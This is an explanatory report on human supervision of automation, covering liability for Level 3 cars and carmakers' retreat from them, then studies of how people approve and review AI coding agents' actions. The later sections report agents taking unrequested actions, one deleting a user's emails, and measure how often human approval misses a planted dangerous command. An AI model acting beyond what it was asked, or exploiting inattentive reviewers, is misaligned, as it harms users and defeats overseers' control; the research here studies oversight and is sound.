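For civil claims, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, including the carmaker. The victim does not have to prove whether the software or the user failed during the handover.

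The British rule fits the evidence on takeover times better than the German one because it protects a slow but willing user for a defined period. But no court has applied it yet, and the government does not plan full implementation until the second half of 2027. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes systems approved under Regulation 157 as performing the driving task "instead of the driver".

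### US states and China

American states differ on who operates a car when its automation is on. Florida's statute treats the automated driving system as the operator, while Texas's 2017 statute treats the system's owner as the operator. In California, the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever switched the technology on. The same Level 3 user could therefore be a passenger for the purposes of a traffic ticket in Florida and the operator in California.

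These definitions mainly determine who has broken a traffic rule. Who pays for a crash depends on each state's law of negligence and defective products. Florida exempts people using a Level 3 or higher system from its texting ban, but a jury could still find somebody who slept through a takeover request negligent. Neither these definitions nor Florida's exemption protects a Level 2 driver, or a safety driver such as Vasquez, whom Arizona prosecuted after the Tempe crash.

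China's first Level 3 permits, issued in December 2025, allowed a Changan model to drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congestion in Chongqing and an Arcfox model at up to 80 km/h in Beijing, both only on designated roads. Designated organisations run the cars. Under pilot rules from 2023, they pay compensation when their car is liable for a crash with the automation on, and can then seek reimbursement from the carmaker or the system's developer.

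Shenzhen's 2022 regulations address private users more directly. If an automated car with a driver is at fault, the driver is liable first and can recover the cost from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. The driver therefore has to prove a software defect, which drivers are poorly equipped to do.

| | Who compensates the injured | Sleeping through a takeover request | Responding slowly |
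|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Keeper and driver, through the insurer | Breach of the duty to stay ready | Fault if the delay is blameworthy |
| Britain | Insurer | Immunity ends with the transition period | No driving offence within the period |
| US states | Depends on negligence and product law | No general rule, possible negligence | No general rule |
| China's pilots | Organisation running the car | Untested for private owners | Untested for private owners |

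### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on shared responsibility comes from a Level 2 crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV (Insurance Journal, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured Angulo.

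McGee settled with the victims' side before the trial. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, because he was not watching the road and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automation's speed control. The jury disagreed in August 2025. It decided that Autopilot's design and rollout had helped enable his inattention, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

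Jurors assigned 33 percent of the responsibility to Tesla and 67 percent to McGee. They put the compensatory damages at about $129 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla's part was:

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

Of this, $19.5 million went to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, figures that Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) also gives. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. More than four-fifths of the $243 million was therefore separate from the division of the loss between the driver and the carmaker. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement.

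In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence at trial "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber argues that the verdict would expand product liability to include a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) has also asked for a reversal.

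Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They must mean three times Tesla's share, since three times the full $129 million would exceed the existing award. That cap would reduce the total to about $170 million and leave the 33 percent finding intact.

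The verdict shows that a driver's duty to supervise does not automatically protect the carmaker. Showing that the automation caused the inattention is harder, as with the two BlueCruise crashes. One jury's percentages of fault do not bind other juries, and an appeal court could still overturn them.

### Whether liability makes supervisors careful

The case for holding drivers liable is that only they can decide to leave their phones alone. If McGee had known that Tesla would pay for everything, he would have had one less reason to keep his eyes on the road. Liability also makes drivers consider the harm they could do to other people.

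Critics argue that the law demands something people cannot do reliably. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* calls passive supervision "a task for which humans are notoriously ill-suited" and objects that the driver remains "100% legally responsible". Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research told WardsAuto that it is difficult to come "back into the loop" after a long period of reduced engagement. The 100% figure is too high, because a carmaker can still be liable for a defective product, as in Florida. A new EU directive on such liability explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But a victim or driver still has to prove the claim, and the carmaker holds most of the data.

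The arguments conflict less if the law distinguishes a driver's choices from the limits of human attention and reaction time. Picking up a phone, drinking and settling down to sleep are choices, and punishment may deter them. Someone who is trying hard can still miss a rare hazard after an hour of faultless automated driving, or need several seconds to understand the traffic. Making that driver pay may compensate the victim, but it will not make the driver react much faster next time.

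A remote penalty has limited effect even on choices. In the earlier example of a car that fails once in 10,000 hours, the driver's expected loss from a crash would have to be about seven times larger before each check was worth the effort. Drivers already risk their own lives, and insurance pays most of the damages. Some of Uber's safety drivers used their phones despite the company's ban. By contrast, lockouts became rarer over the month in the Tesla monitoring study, which suggests that a small, immediate penalty may work better than a large, unlikely one.

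Only the carmaker can build in that kind of penalty, and it has less reason to do so if the driver bears the whole cost of a crash. Shared liability gives the carmaker a reason, but it works slowly. The Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash, whereas European regulators got Tesla to tighten its driver monitoring within months of the Dutch approval.

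## Carmakers' withdrawals from Level 3, and who is still building it

A carmaker may drop Level 3 because it has learned something about its drivers from test footage and customer data that outside researchers do not see, or because the product was losing money. Companies that rejected Level 3 before 2018 mostly blamed human inattention, while those that gave it up in 2025 and 2026 mostly blamed cost and weak demand.

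### Google's trial with its own employees

In autumn 2012 Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the motorway part of their commutes. They drove onto the motorway, settled into a lane and switched on the automation. According to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), written when Waymo was still a Google project, volunteers had to pay attention 100 percent of the time and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed a form promising this and knew cameras were filming them. Google also warned that it would take the car away from anyone who broke the rules, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*.

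The volunteers found their commutes less tiring but did not keep their promise. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. In 2017 Waymo showed reporters videos of people napping, putting on makeup and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 mph (Dave, 2017, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*). John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive at the time, said the company had abandoned the approach a couple of days after a test user's nap. He thought drivers struggled to take over "because they have lost contextual awareness".

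The accounts differ on some details. Waymo later dated the filmed tests to 2013. Fortune (2016), citing project director Chris Urmson, reported that 140 employees had tested the cars, whereas Jalopnik mentions only a handful. A rate of inattention cannot be calculated from the trial without firm numbers of participants and lapses.

Google's trial was also closer to a test of Level 2 than of Level 3, because Google told the volunteers to watch the road the whole time. Level 3 drivers may look away, so napping is the only behaviour in the videos that would clearly stop a Level 3 system from working as designed. The trial is good evidence that a promise, a camera and the threat of losing the car do not keep everyone attentive, but only indirect evidence about whether people who are allowed to look away can take over when asked.

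Google cited other researchers' studies of how long drivers take to respond. In one, drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In another, some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert, during which a car at 65 mph travels nearly 500 metres. Google also wanted to remove the driver so that it could transport people who cannot drive.

### Ford and Volvo's case for skipping a level

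In February 2017 Bloomberg reported that Ford engineers were dozing off while supervising test cars. Ford had tried buzzers, warning lights, vibrating seats and a second engineer in the car, according to the story, which also appeared in Insurance Journal as *Snoozing While Cruising Argues for Full Autonomy in Vehicles* (2017). Raj Nair, Ford's head of product development, said it was human nature to start trusting the vehicle and feel no need to pay attention.

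Ford then denied that its engineers had fallen asleep, but it did not address the alarms, according to Brzozowski (2017) in *Ford Denies Report That Engineers Are Dozing In Self-Driving Test Cars*. It also conceded the underlying concern about trust, saying that high automation "could provide a false sense of security".

Ford planned to go straight to Level 4 in 2021 with a ride-hailing car that had no steering wheel or pedals. Its chief executive, Mark Fields, also objected that buyers would not see why they should pay extra for a Level 3 car that still needed their attention. Ford had tried tracking drivers' faces and eyes to check that they were ready to take over, and Nair complained that the car was "yelling at you all the time".

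Volvo's managers made the strongest claims about human limits. Peter Mertens, its research chief, said people could need 10 to 35 seconds to re-engage fully with driving, according to The Drive's *Volvo R&D Chief on Tesla’s Autopilot*. Håkan Samuelsson, the chief executive, told Bloomberg that research showed it would take "two minutes or more". Both figures are far above the average of two to three seconds in takeover experiments, which measure only the first driving action. Fully understanding the traffic takes longer, but Volvo's estimates differ by a factor of up to 12. If Samuelsson were right, a car at 130 km/h would have to drive itself for more than 4 kilometres after a takeover request, which would leave little need for the driver.

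Volvo also disliked the division of responsibility at Level 3. In Robotics Law Journal's *Level 3 Automation* (2017), a Volvo safety manager objected that the driver doesn't have to monitor the car but is still responsible if something happens.

In 2016 Trent Victor, a Volvo safety engineer, called Level 3 unsafe and contrasted it with Volvo's planned Level 4 car, which would stop by itself if the driver was asleep or watching a film (The Verge's *Volvo autonomous car engineer calls Tesla’s Autopilot a ‘wannabe’*). UN Regulation No. 157 now requires Level 3 cars to do the same, which deals with part of this criticism.

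Other companies disagreed at the time. Amnon Shashua, co-founder of Mobileye, which supplied Level 3 technology to several carmakers, thought a 30-second warning was long enough to wake even a sleeping driver. Nidhi Kalra of the research organisation RAND told a congressional hearing that Level 3 might increase crashes, but that the evidence was too weak to justify a ban.

The companies arguing against Level 3 were all promoting driverless cars, so their argument also helped to sell their plans. Neither Ford nor Volvo concluded that people were too inattentive for Level 2, since Volvo was already selling Pilot Assist and Ford went on to sell the hands-free BlueCruise. In 2022 Volvo even announced an unsupervised motorway mode called Ride Pilot (Hawkins, *Volvo confident it can get its ‘unsupervised’ highway driving mode approved*).

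### The Level 3 cars people could buy

In 2017 Audi announced the first Level 3 system for a production car, the A8 saloon. Traffic Jam Pilot would have driven at up to 60 km/h in nose-to-tail traffic on roads with a barrier between the two directions, according to Just Auto. Audi sold the A8 with the feature switched off and never activated it, so no customer ever tested it. In May 2020 Audi said it could not get such a function approved anywhere in the world (Autovista24's *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy* (2020)). Its development chief also pointed out that the A8 was by then well into its model life (SlashGear's *Audi Abandons Self-Driving Plans For Current Flagship*). Regulation 157 took effect eight months later, so Audi's system failed mainly because it came before the law.

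Honda put a Level 3 car, the Legend, on the road in 2021, but made only 100. Electronic Design's *World's First Level 3 Self-Driving Production Car Now Available in Japan* reported that Honda would only lease the car and priced it at 11 million yen, about $102,000. The system worked in congested expressway traffic below 50 km/h, according to Trend Micro. When the driver needed to take over, indicator lights on the steering wheel, the navigation screen and the glovebox turned from blue to blinking orange, Honda explained at the launch.

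Mercedes-Benz and BMW followed with options on their most expensive cars.

| System | On sale from | Top speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, Germany | May 2022 | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | €5,000–7,000 for three years |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, California and Nevada | December 2023 | 40 mph (64 km/h) | $2,500 a year |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3, Germany | March 2024 | 60 km/h | €6,000 |

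Hawkins reports in *Mercedes temporarily scraps its Level 3 ‘eyes-off’ driving feature* that Drive Pilot also needed a vehicle in front, readable lane markings, clear weather, daylight and a motorway that Mercedes had mapped. BMW's system worked in the dark as well as in daylight, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, but only on motorways with physically separated carriageways.

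An owner could therefore use either system mostly in traffic jams. A BMW owner who spent ten minutes in a suitable jam on each of 220 working days a year would get 110 hours of eyes-off driving over three years, at about €55 an hour. With half an hour a day, the price would fall to about €18 an hour.

The only sales figure for Drive Pilot in California comes from state records obtained by Jones (2024) for *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S*. About four months after the launch, dealers there had made 65 equipped cars available and sold one. Mercedes would not confirm its sales. Sales started very slowly, though the figure excludes Nevada and all later sales.

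### The reasons for stopping

Stellantis, whose brands include Jeep and Peugeot, shelved its Level 3 system before selling any cars with it. In February 2025 it had described the software as ready for deployment. Six months later, three people familiar with the programme attributed the decision to high costs, technical problems and doubts about consumer demand, according to Reuters' *Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025). The company cited only "limited market demand" and said the technology was still available.

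In January 2026 Mercedes paused Drive Pilot and left it out of the revised S-Class, citing middling demand and high production costs. Its spokesman Tobias Mueller told Hawkins, "We don’t want to offer a system which customer-wise doesn’t have much benefits". Mercedes had also ended its contract with Luminar, the system's lidar supplier, because Luminar had not met its requirements. The company told WardsAuto that it would have had to certify Level 3 state by state in the United States.

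BMW made the same decision in February 2026 for its revised 7 Series. heise's *Autonomous Driving* attributes the decision to limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. A BMW spokesperson also said the system, its validation and "regulatory monitoring" were still very expensive, according to Movemnt. In March, BMW's research chief, Joachim Post, said demand was still too low to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would return to it if that changed, according to S&P Global (2026).

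The Level 2 system that BMW offers instead is much easier to sell. It costs €1,450 on the iX3, works at up to 130 km/h, and is approved in 60 countries, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*.

### Whether drivers' failures ended Level 3

Mercedes, BMW and Stellantis gave reasons for withdrawing that concerned costs, customers and regulation, and none of them cited failed takeovers. Their explanations therefore don't support the common claim that the withdrawals prove drivers cannot take back control safely. The lack of any mention of failed takeovers is only weak evidence that takeovers went well, because a company withdrawing a luxury option has little reason to volunteer that some customers did not respond when asked to take over.

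A better test would be how often a Level 3 car had to stop by itself because nobody took over. Regulation 157 requires a recorder, so the two German companies should be able to count these cases. Showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one takeover in 10,000 ends in a crash would require about 30,000 crash-free takeovers. Honda's 100 cars would reach that number after 300 takeovers each, but all at traffic-jam speeds, where drivers have the most time to take over.

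Concern about human inattention is also unlikely to be the main reason for the move to Level 2, because Level 2 requires more attention from the driver. The owner of a BMW with Personal Pilot could answer emails at 60 km/h until the car signaled them to take over. With the new system, the owner has to watch the road at 130 km/h and notice any hazard the car misses, with no guarantee of a warning.

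Liability is a more convincing explanation, although it comes from market analysts and not from the companies' own announcements. S&P Global argues that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3, while the driver remains responsible at Level 2. TechInsights' *China, the Remaining Major Market for Level 3* (2026) reports that companies outside China increasingly see Level 3 as a commercial "liability trap". The law does not divide liability this neatly, since a Level 3 driver can still be liable in Germany and Tesla lost the Benavides case over a Level 2 system. But carmakers do bear more of the cost of a failure at Level 3, so their preference for Level 2 reflects its lower cost to them and is little evidence of which system is safer.

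Human limits may still have contributed indirectly to the withdrawals by making Level 3 expensive. A Level 3 car has to keep driving after a part fails, because the person may take ten seconds to respond or may not respond at all. Mercedes told WardsAuto that turning its new Level 2 system into a Level 3 one would mainly require fully redundant steering, braking and power. The car would need these backups less if people could take over instantly. The companies have not published cost breakdowns, so it is unclear how much drivers' slow responses add to the cost of Level 3.

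### Level 3 plans in late 2026

China is the main place where companies are still putting Level 3 cars on the road. TechInsights described the trials there in April 2026 as low-speed and confined to a single lane. It called them tests to support future regulation and Level 4 development, not commercial launches. The government is working on a second batch of pilot approvals, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). A mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect in July 2027 (TechNode, *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*, 2026).

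Volkswagen hopes to deliver its first Level 3 functions in China as early as the second half of 2027. It has begun testing in Hefei, but Lambert notes that the company did not say how many cars it is using or on which roads.

General Motors has the most ambitious plan for private owners. It intends to introduce eyes-off driving on the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028, and in October 2026 it said that its best-selling large SUVs and pickups would follow (Chilton, 2026, *Forget DoorDash, GM Wants Your Next Car To Run Errands For You*). That would take Level 3 well beyond luxury saloons. GM has started track tests but has not set dates for the other models (EconoTimes, 2026). Stellantis said its own system was ready only six months before news broke that the company had shelved it, so GM's announcement is stronger evidence of what GM expects people to want than of what it will sell.

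Mercedes is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). In the meantime, it plans to launch hands-free Level 2 driving in 2027 (Slovick, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz to Launch Hands-Free Automated Driving in 2027*).

The main commercial weakness of the first Level 3 cars was that owners could hardly ever use the system. One that works at normal motorway speed would fix this, but it would also make takeovers harder, because a faster car needs more of the available time for braking. The low speed limits that made Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot so hard to sell also protected their drivers, so the faster systems will be a much tougher test of whether people can take over.

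## Studies of people approving and watching AI agents

The supervisor of an AI agent usually has more time than a driver, because the agent can stop and wait for an answer. Still, in one experiment, more than 1,000 paid testers approved 86 percent of clearly dangerous commands. In a smaller experiment, programmers failed to fix 61 percent of the hidden defects in an agent's finished code. Most of this research is about software developers, who adopted agents earlier than people in other professions.

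### Approving actions and reviewing results

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, writes software by reading and editing files and running commands. Its user can approve actions one at a time. Before running a command, the agent shows it in a permission prompt and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. The user can instead let the agent work and then review the result by reading the code, running tests or going through a log.

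Requiring approval can prevent harm, but the user has to predict what a command will do, often while doing other work, and sees only one step at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. For example, a user may allow an agent to export a customer list and to email suppliers, but not to email the list to a supplier.

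When a person reviews an AI agent's work after it has acted, the review covers the combined result but comes too late to stop a deletion. It can also miss actions that leave no trace in the code, such as reading a file of passwords, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026).

### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

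But careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless. Suppose that one prompt in 200 deserves a refusal:

| User | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only what is dangerous | 100% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Also refuses some pointless commands | 100% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Refuses 3 percent at random | 3% | 3% | 97% |
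| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Two of these users have the same approval rate, although one catches every dangerous command and the other almost none.

The rise from 93 to 97 percent is also ambiguous, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving rather than from growing trust.

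Other figures are better evidence that users dislike the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they do push back on some requests, though they may only have preferred a different approach.

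Some prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. Like crash investigations, these reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often approval fails.

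### One dangerous command among many routine ones

To measure whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

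Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. About 17 percent refused when it came early in a session, and about 5 percent refused when it came after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue can explain only a small part of this failure. If the early rate had held throughout, testers would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and would still have approved about 874. By contrast, the observers in Mackworth's clock test caught about 85 percent of signals in their first half-hour. Most testers seem not to have been checking for danger even at the start.

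The decline is also less certain than the overall result. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor assigned the timing at random. If the vendor did not, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the commands, so they do not seem to have been unusually hard to recognise. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also did not report how often they refused harmless commands, so it is unclear how much of the 13.6 percent came from spotting the danger. It published the test to justify making the automated check the default in place of manual approval, so it had an interest in people doing poorly.

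Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. It examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, and flagged sessions are not typical, so these figures show that serious mistakes get past manual approval but not how often.

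### When people refuse more

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them.

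The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary ones. Only 21 percent allowed an unrequested public post saying the user was travelling, while 88 percent allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Many probably thought the call was helpful, so not every approval was an oversight. Excluding the call, participants blocked 68 percent of the unrequested actions.

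The conditions were much easier than in Anthropic's test. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, the prompts described them in plain language, and participants had just answered questions about similar actions. Participants took about 8 seconds per action. Together, the two experiments suggest that people can judge prompts reasonably well when problems are common and easy to understand, but often don't when problems are rare. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most.

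Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Another 35 participants set rules in advance for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They received an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for participants who had to review every action individually. However, they approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, while the other group approved 40 percent.

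Part of that gap arises because anyone who chose "never" got no prompt, so the people who answered prompts were the more permissive ones. But even counting automatic blocks, the group with rules stopped only 40 percent of unrequested actions. Yan recruited some of this group separately after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

### Reviewing code that looks finished

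*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how people review an agent's completed work. Each of the 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more it had a silent defect, which the study's automatic checks did not detect. In the other two it had a visible failure, which made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem.

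Participants could read and edit the code, try their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before moving on, but were warned in the instructions that these covered only basic functions.

In one task, the agent wrote code to total a gym member's charges. The silent defect was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

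Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent), excluding one task that had no usable result. The rate ranged from 75 percent for the refund defect to 8 percent for one that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. As expected, participants readily identified the visible failures, because they could not finish the task until the checks passed.

The reviewers went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases. The table shows where the 43 unsuccessful reviews went wrong.

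| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of success. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better predictor. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time would have gone into the repair.

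Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze. Overall, they shifted their gaze less often during successful reviews (147 fixations a minute versus 167). But the pattern reversed among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, so gaze was not a reliable sign of a good review. Long pauses in typing were more common in successful reviews, perhaps because people were reading or thinking. Monitoring software that treats activity as a sign of attention could therefore mistake attentive reviewers for inattentive ones.

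The success rate rose from 28 percent in the first three tasks to 51 percent in the last three, after participants had seen the results of their first round. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent. A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six participants, so it is only suggestive.

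The experiment probably made people more suspicious than they would be at work, because four of every six tasks contained a defect. But the tasks had no real consequences, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

### What developers say they do

Developers describe similar shortcuts in their own work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Most rarely watched an agent while it worked, and put more effort into planning the task beforehand and reviewing the result. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, the assumption that failed in the silent-defect experiment. Some were much stricter, including one who read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system.

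Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' company, and all were regular users, so the interviews show that these habits exist but not how common they are.

Wu and colleagues report a survey of 203 developers from August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Careful code review is therefore a poor indicator of whether someone reads permission prompts.

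Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents did not approve actions more carefully. Seventy percent of them often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might have explained both the awareness and the habit. These are self-reports, and a quick approval can be sensible when the command is familiar and harmless.

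### Experienced users interrupt more often

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the main evidence that users don't simply become more careless with experience. New users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

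Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This could well be a better way to supervise, because the user follows the direction of the work instead of judging hundreds of harmless commands one by one.

The figures do not show that it is better, though. Someone asked to approve each command can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steered new users towards approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data more cautiously, under the heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even they let about 91 percent of turns pass without interrupting.

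Counts of interruptions, like counts of test-car disengagements, also include only the problems the supervisor noticed. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions may mean only that the agent needed less correction.

Most interruptions also seem to aim at completing the task rather than preventing harm. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky command. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people supervising agents on websites stepped in when the agent got stuck or ignored a requirement such as a price limit, though some also took over early to avoid a mistake they could not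 undo.

In the silent-defect experiment, participants with better Python skills were better at fixing defects, but those with more experience of AI agents were not. With 36 participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit of experience. Researchers could directly compare people who approve each step with people who watch and interrupt by planting the same harmful action in long sessions of both kinds.

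### Work that lasts for hours or days

Since August 2026, Claude Code's automated check has handled most approvals by default for users on several plans, so their main task is increasingly to review what the agent has done. Anthropic says that the robotaxi developer Nuro, for example, runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished code in the morning. None of these studies tested how well people supervise a run that long.

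| Evidence | Work that people supervised | What it leaves open about long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's planted command | One session, sometimes with more than 50 prompts | Whether a reviewer would find the damage afterwards |
| Yan's experiment | 18 actions, in about two and a half minutes | Whether people stay as selective after weeks of use |
| Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment | Six tasks, each for a single function | Whether people catch errors that involve many files |
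| Anthropic's usage data | Mostly short turns, with a median of 45 seconds | Whether interruptions catch the serious mistakes |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews | Mostly small tasks | How developers would supervise larger ones |
| Wu and colleagues' survey | Developers' usual work, as they remember it | How many mistakes they miss |

Field data on long runs are scarce, partly because such runs were rare until recently. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. In early January 2026, only one turn in 1,000 in Anthropic's data lasted more than about 45 minutes.

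People also have much more time to form habits in real use than in an experiment. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, while Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes.

Longer runs already seem harder to supervise. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent started doing things nobody had asked for. Another had seen an agent make an important technical decision, then forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere in the project. A reviewer can find such an inconsistency only by comparing distant parts of the work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58 percent of developers found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents, and 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

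In the silent-defect experiment, participants who fixed a defect spent 10.8 minutes on a single function. At that rate, reviewing 100 functions from an overnight run would take about 18 hours. This estimate is rough because it includes time spent instructing the agent and repairing the code, but excludes time needed to check how the functions fit together.

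## Which findings from driving carry over to AI agents

People who supervise cars and people who supervise AI agents are both bad at catching rare failures. The timings from driving research are of little use for agents, because an agent, unlike a moving car, can usually wait for an answer. But an agent's mistake may look like finished work, while a driver who is watching the road can generally see that something is wrong.

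### How the two jobs differ

| | Driver supervising a car | User supervising an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Seconds | Hours, if the agent waits |
| Can the system pause? | Only by stopping on the road | Usually, between two actions |
| Is the harm reversible? | Not if somebody is badly hurt | Often for edited files, not for sent emails or leaked data |
| How visible is a failure? | Usually obvious to someone watching the road | Sometimes only a specific test reveals it |
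| Decisions per hour | Few, but the driver has to watch continuously | Anything from none to dozens |
| Could the supervisor do the work alone? | Yes | Not always |

An agent supervisor's biggest advantage over a safety driver is being able to wait. A user looking at a permission prompt can spend ten minutes finding out what the command does, or ask a colleague.

The advantage disappears if the agent acts without asking. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, mentions an alignment director at Meta who watched an agent delete all her emails. Such a user has limited time to intervene, as a driver does, but no equivalent of a brake pedal. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) adds that agents can act across many systems at once, so a small mistake can cascade.

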